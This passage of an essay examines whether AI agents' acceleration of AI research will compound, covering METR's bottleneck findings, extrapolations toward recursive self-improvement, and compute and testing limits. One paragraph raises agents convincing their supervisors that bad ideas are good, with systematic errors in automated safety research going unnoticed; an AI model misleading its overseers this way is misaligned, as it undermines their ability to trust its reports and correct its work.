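If the doubling is real, it shows that AI has sped up research, but not that the acceleration will continue. That depends on whether research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder:

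time for next step = time for this step × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step takes a year and each step lets AI speed up research by another factor of 1.5. If each step needs 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the second takes about 10 months and ten steps take four and a half years. If each needs 1.8 times as much, the second takes more than 14 months and ten steps take 26 years.

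METR saw no strong sign that progress was getting harder, and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop it within 12 months. It changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic's compute also kept growing throughout the period, though no faster than before, so nobody has observed whether the loop would continue without more chips.

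Zvi gives more weight to the trend. He writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the easiest tasks to hand over probably went first. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. But forecasters have recently been too cautious. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

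### What more agents can't speed up

Agents can propose experiments much faster than laboratories can run them. In August 2026, OpenAI's new security rules cut the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models expanded and made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, so a thousand more good proposals would mostly have had to wait for compute. An idea that needs a new kind of chip would take years longer, whether a person or an AI thought of it.

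Small tests help only with ideas that work at small scale. Agents that keep only what performs best after half an hour on one chip would discard methods like the compute-dependent ones that Sanderson's team tested. They could instead learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the results of experiments. Such a model would have to learn from past experiments, so it would be least reliable for an idea unlike any before it.

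Without a quick way to score ideas, agents may also convince themselves and their supervisors that a bad idea is good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Researchers trying to build more capable AI can eventually check for such errors by training a large model and seeing what it can do, but a bad idea would then have used up one of the few large training runs they can afford.

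Some methods take a long time to test, whatever the budget. With five agents working in parallel, testing 150 methods takes 30 rounds, or 15 hours of training at half an hour per round. If each round took a month, the same search would take two and a half years. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but agents couldn't use the results of one attempt to plan another that was already running. Continual learning has this problem, because the only direct way to find out whether a model can keep learning for months is to test it for months.
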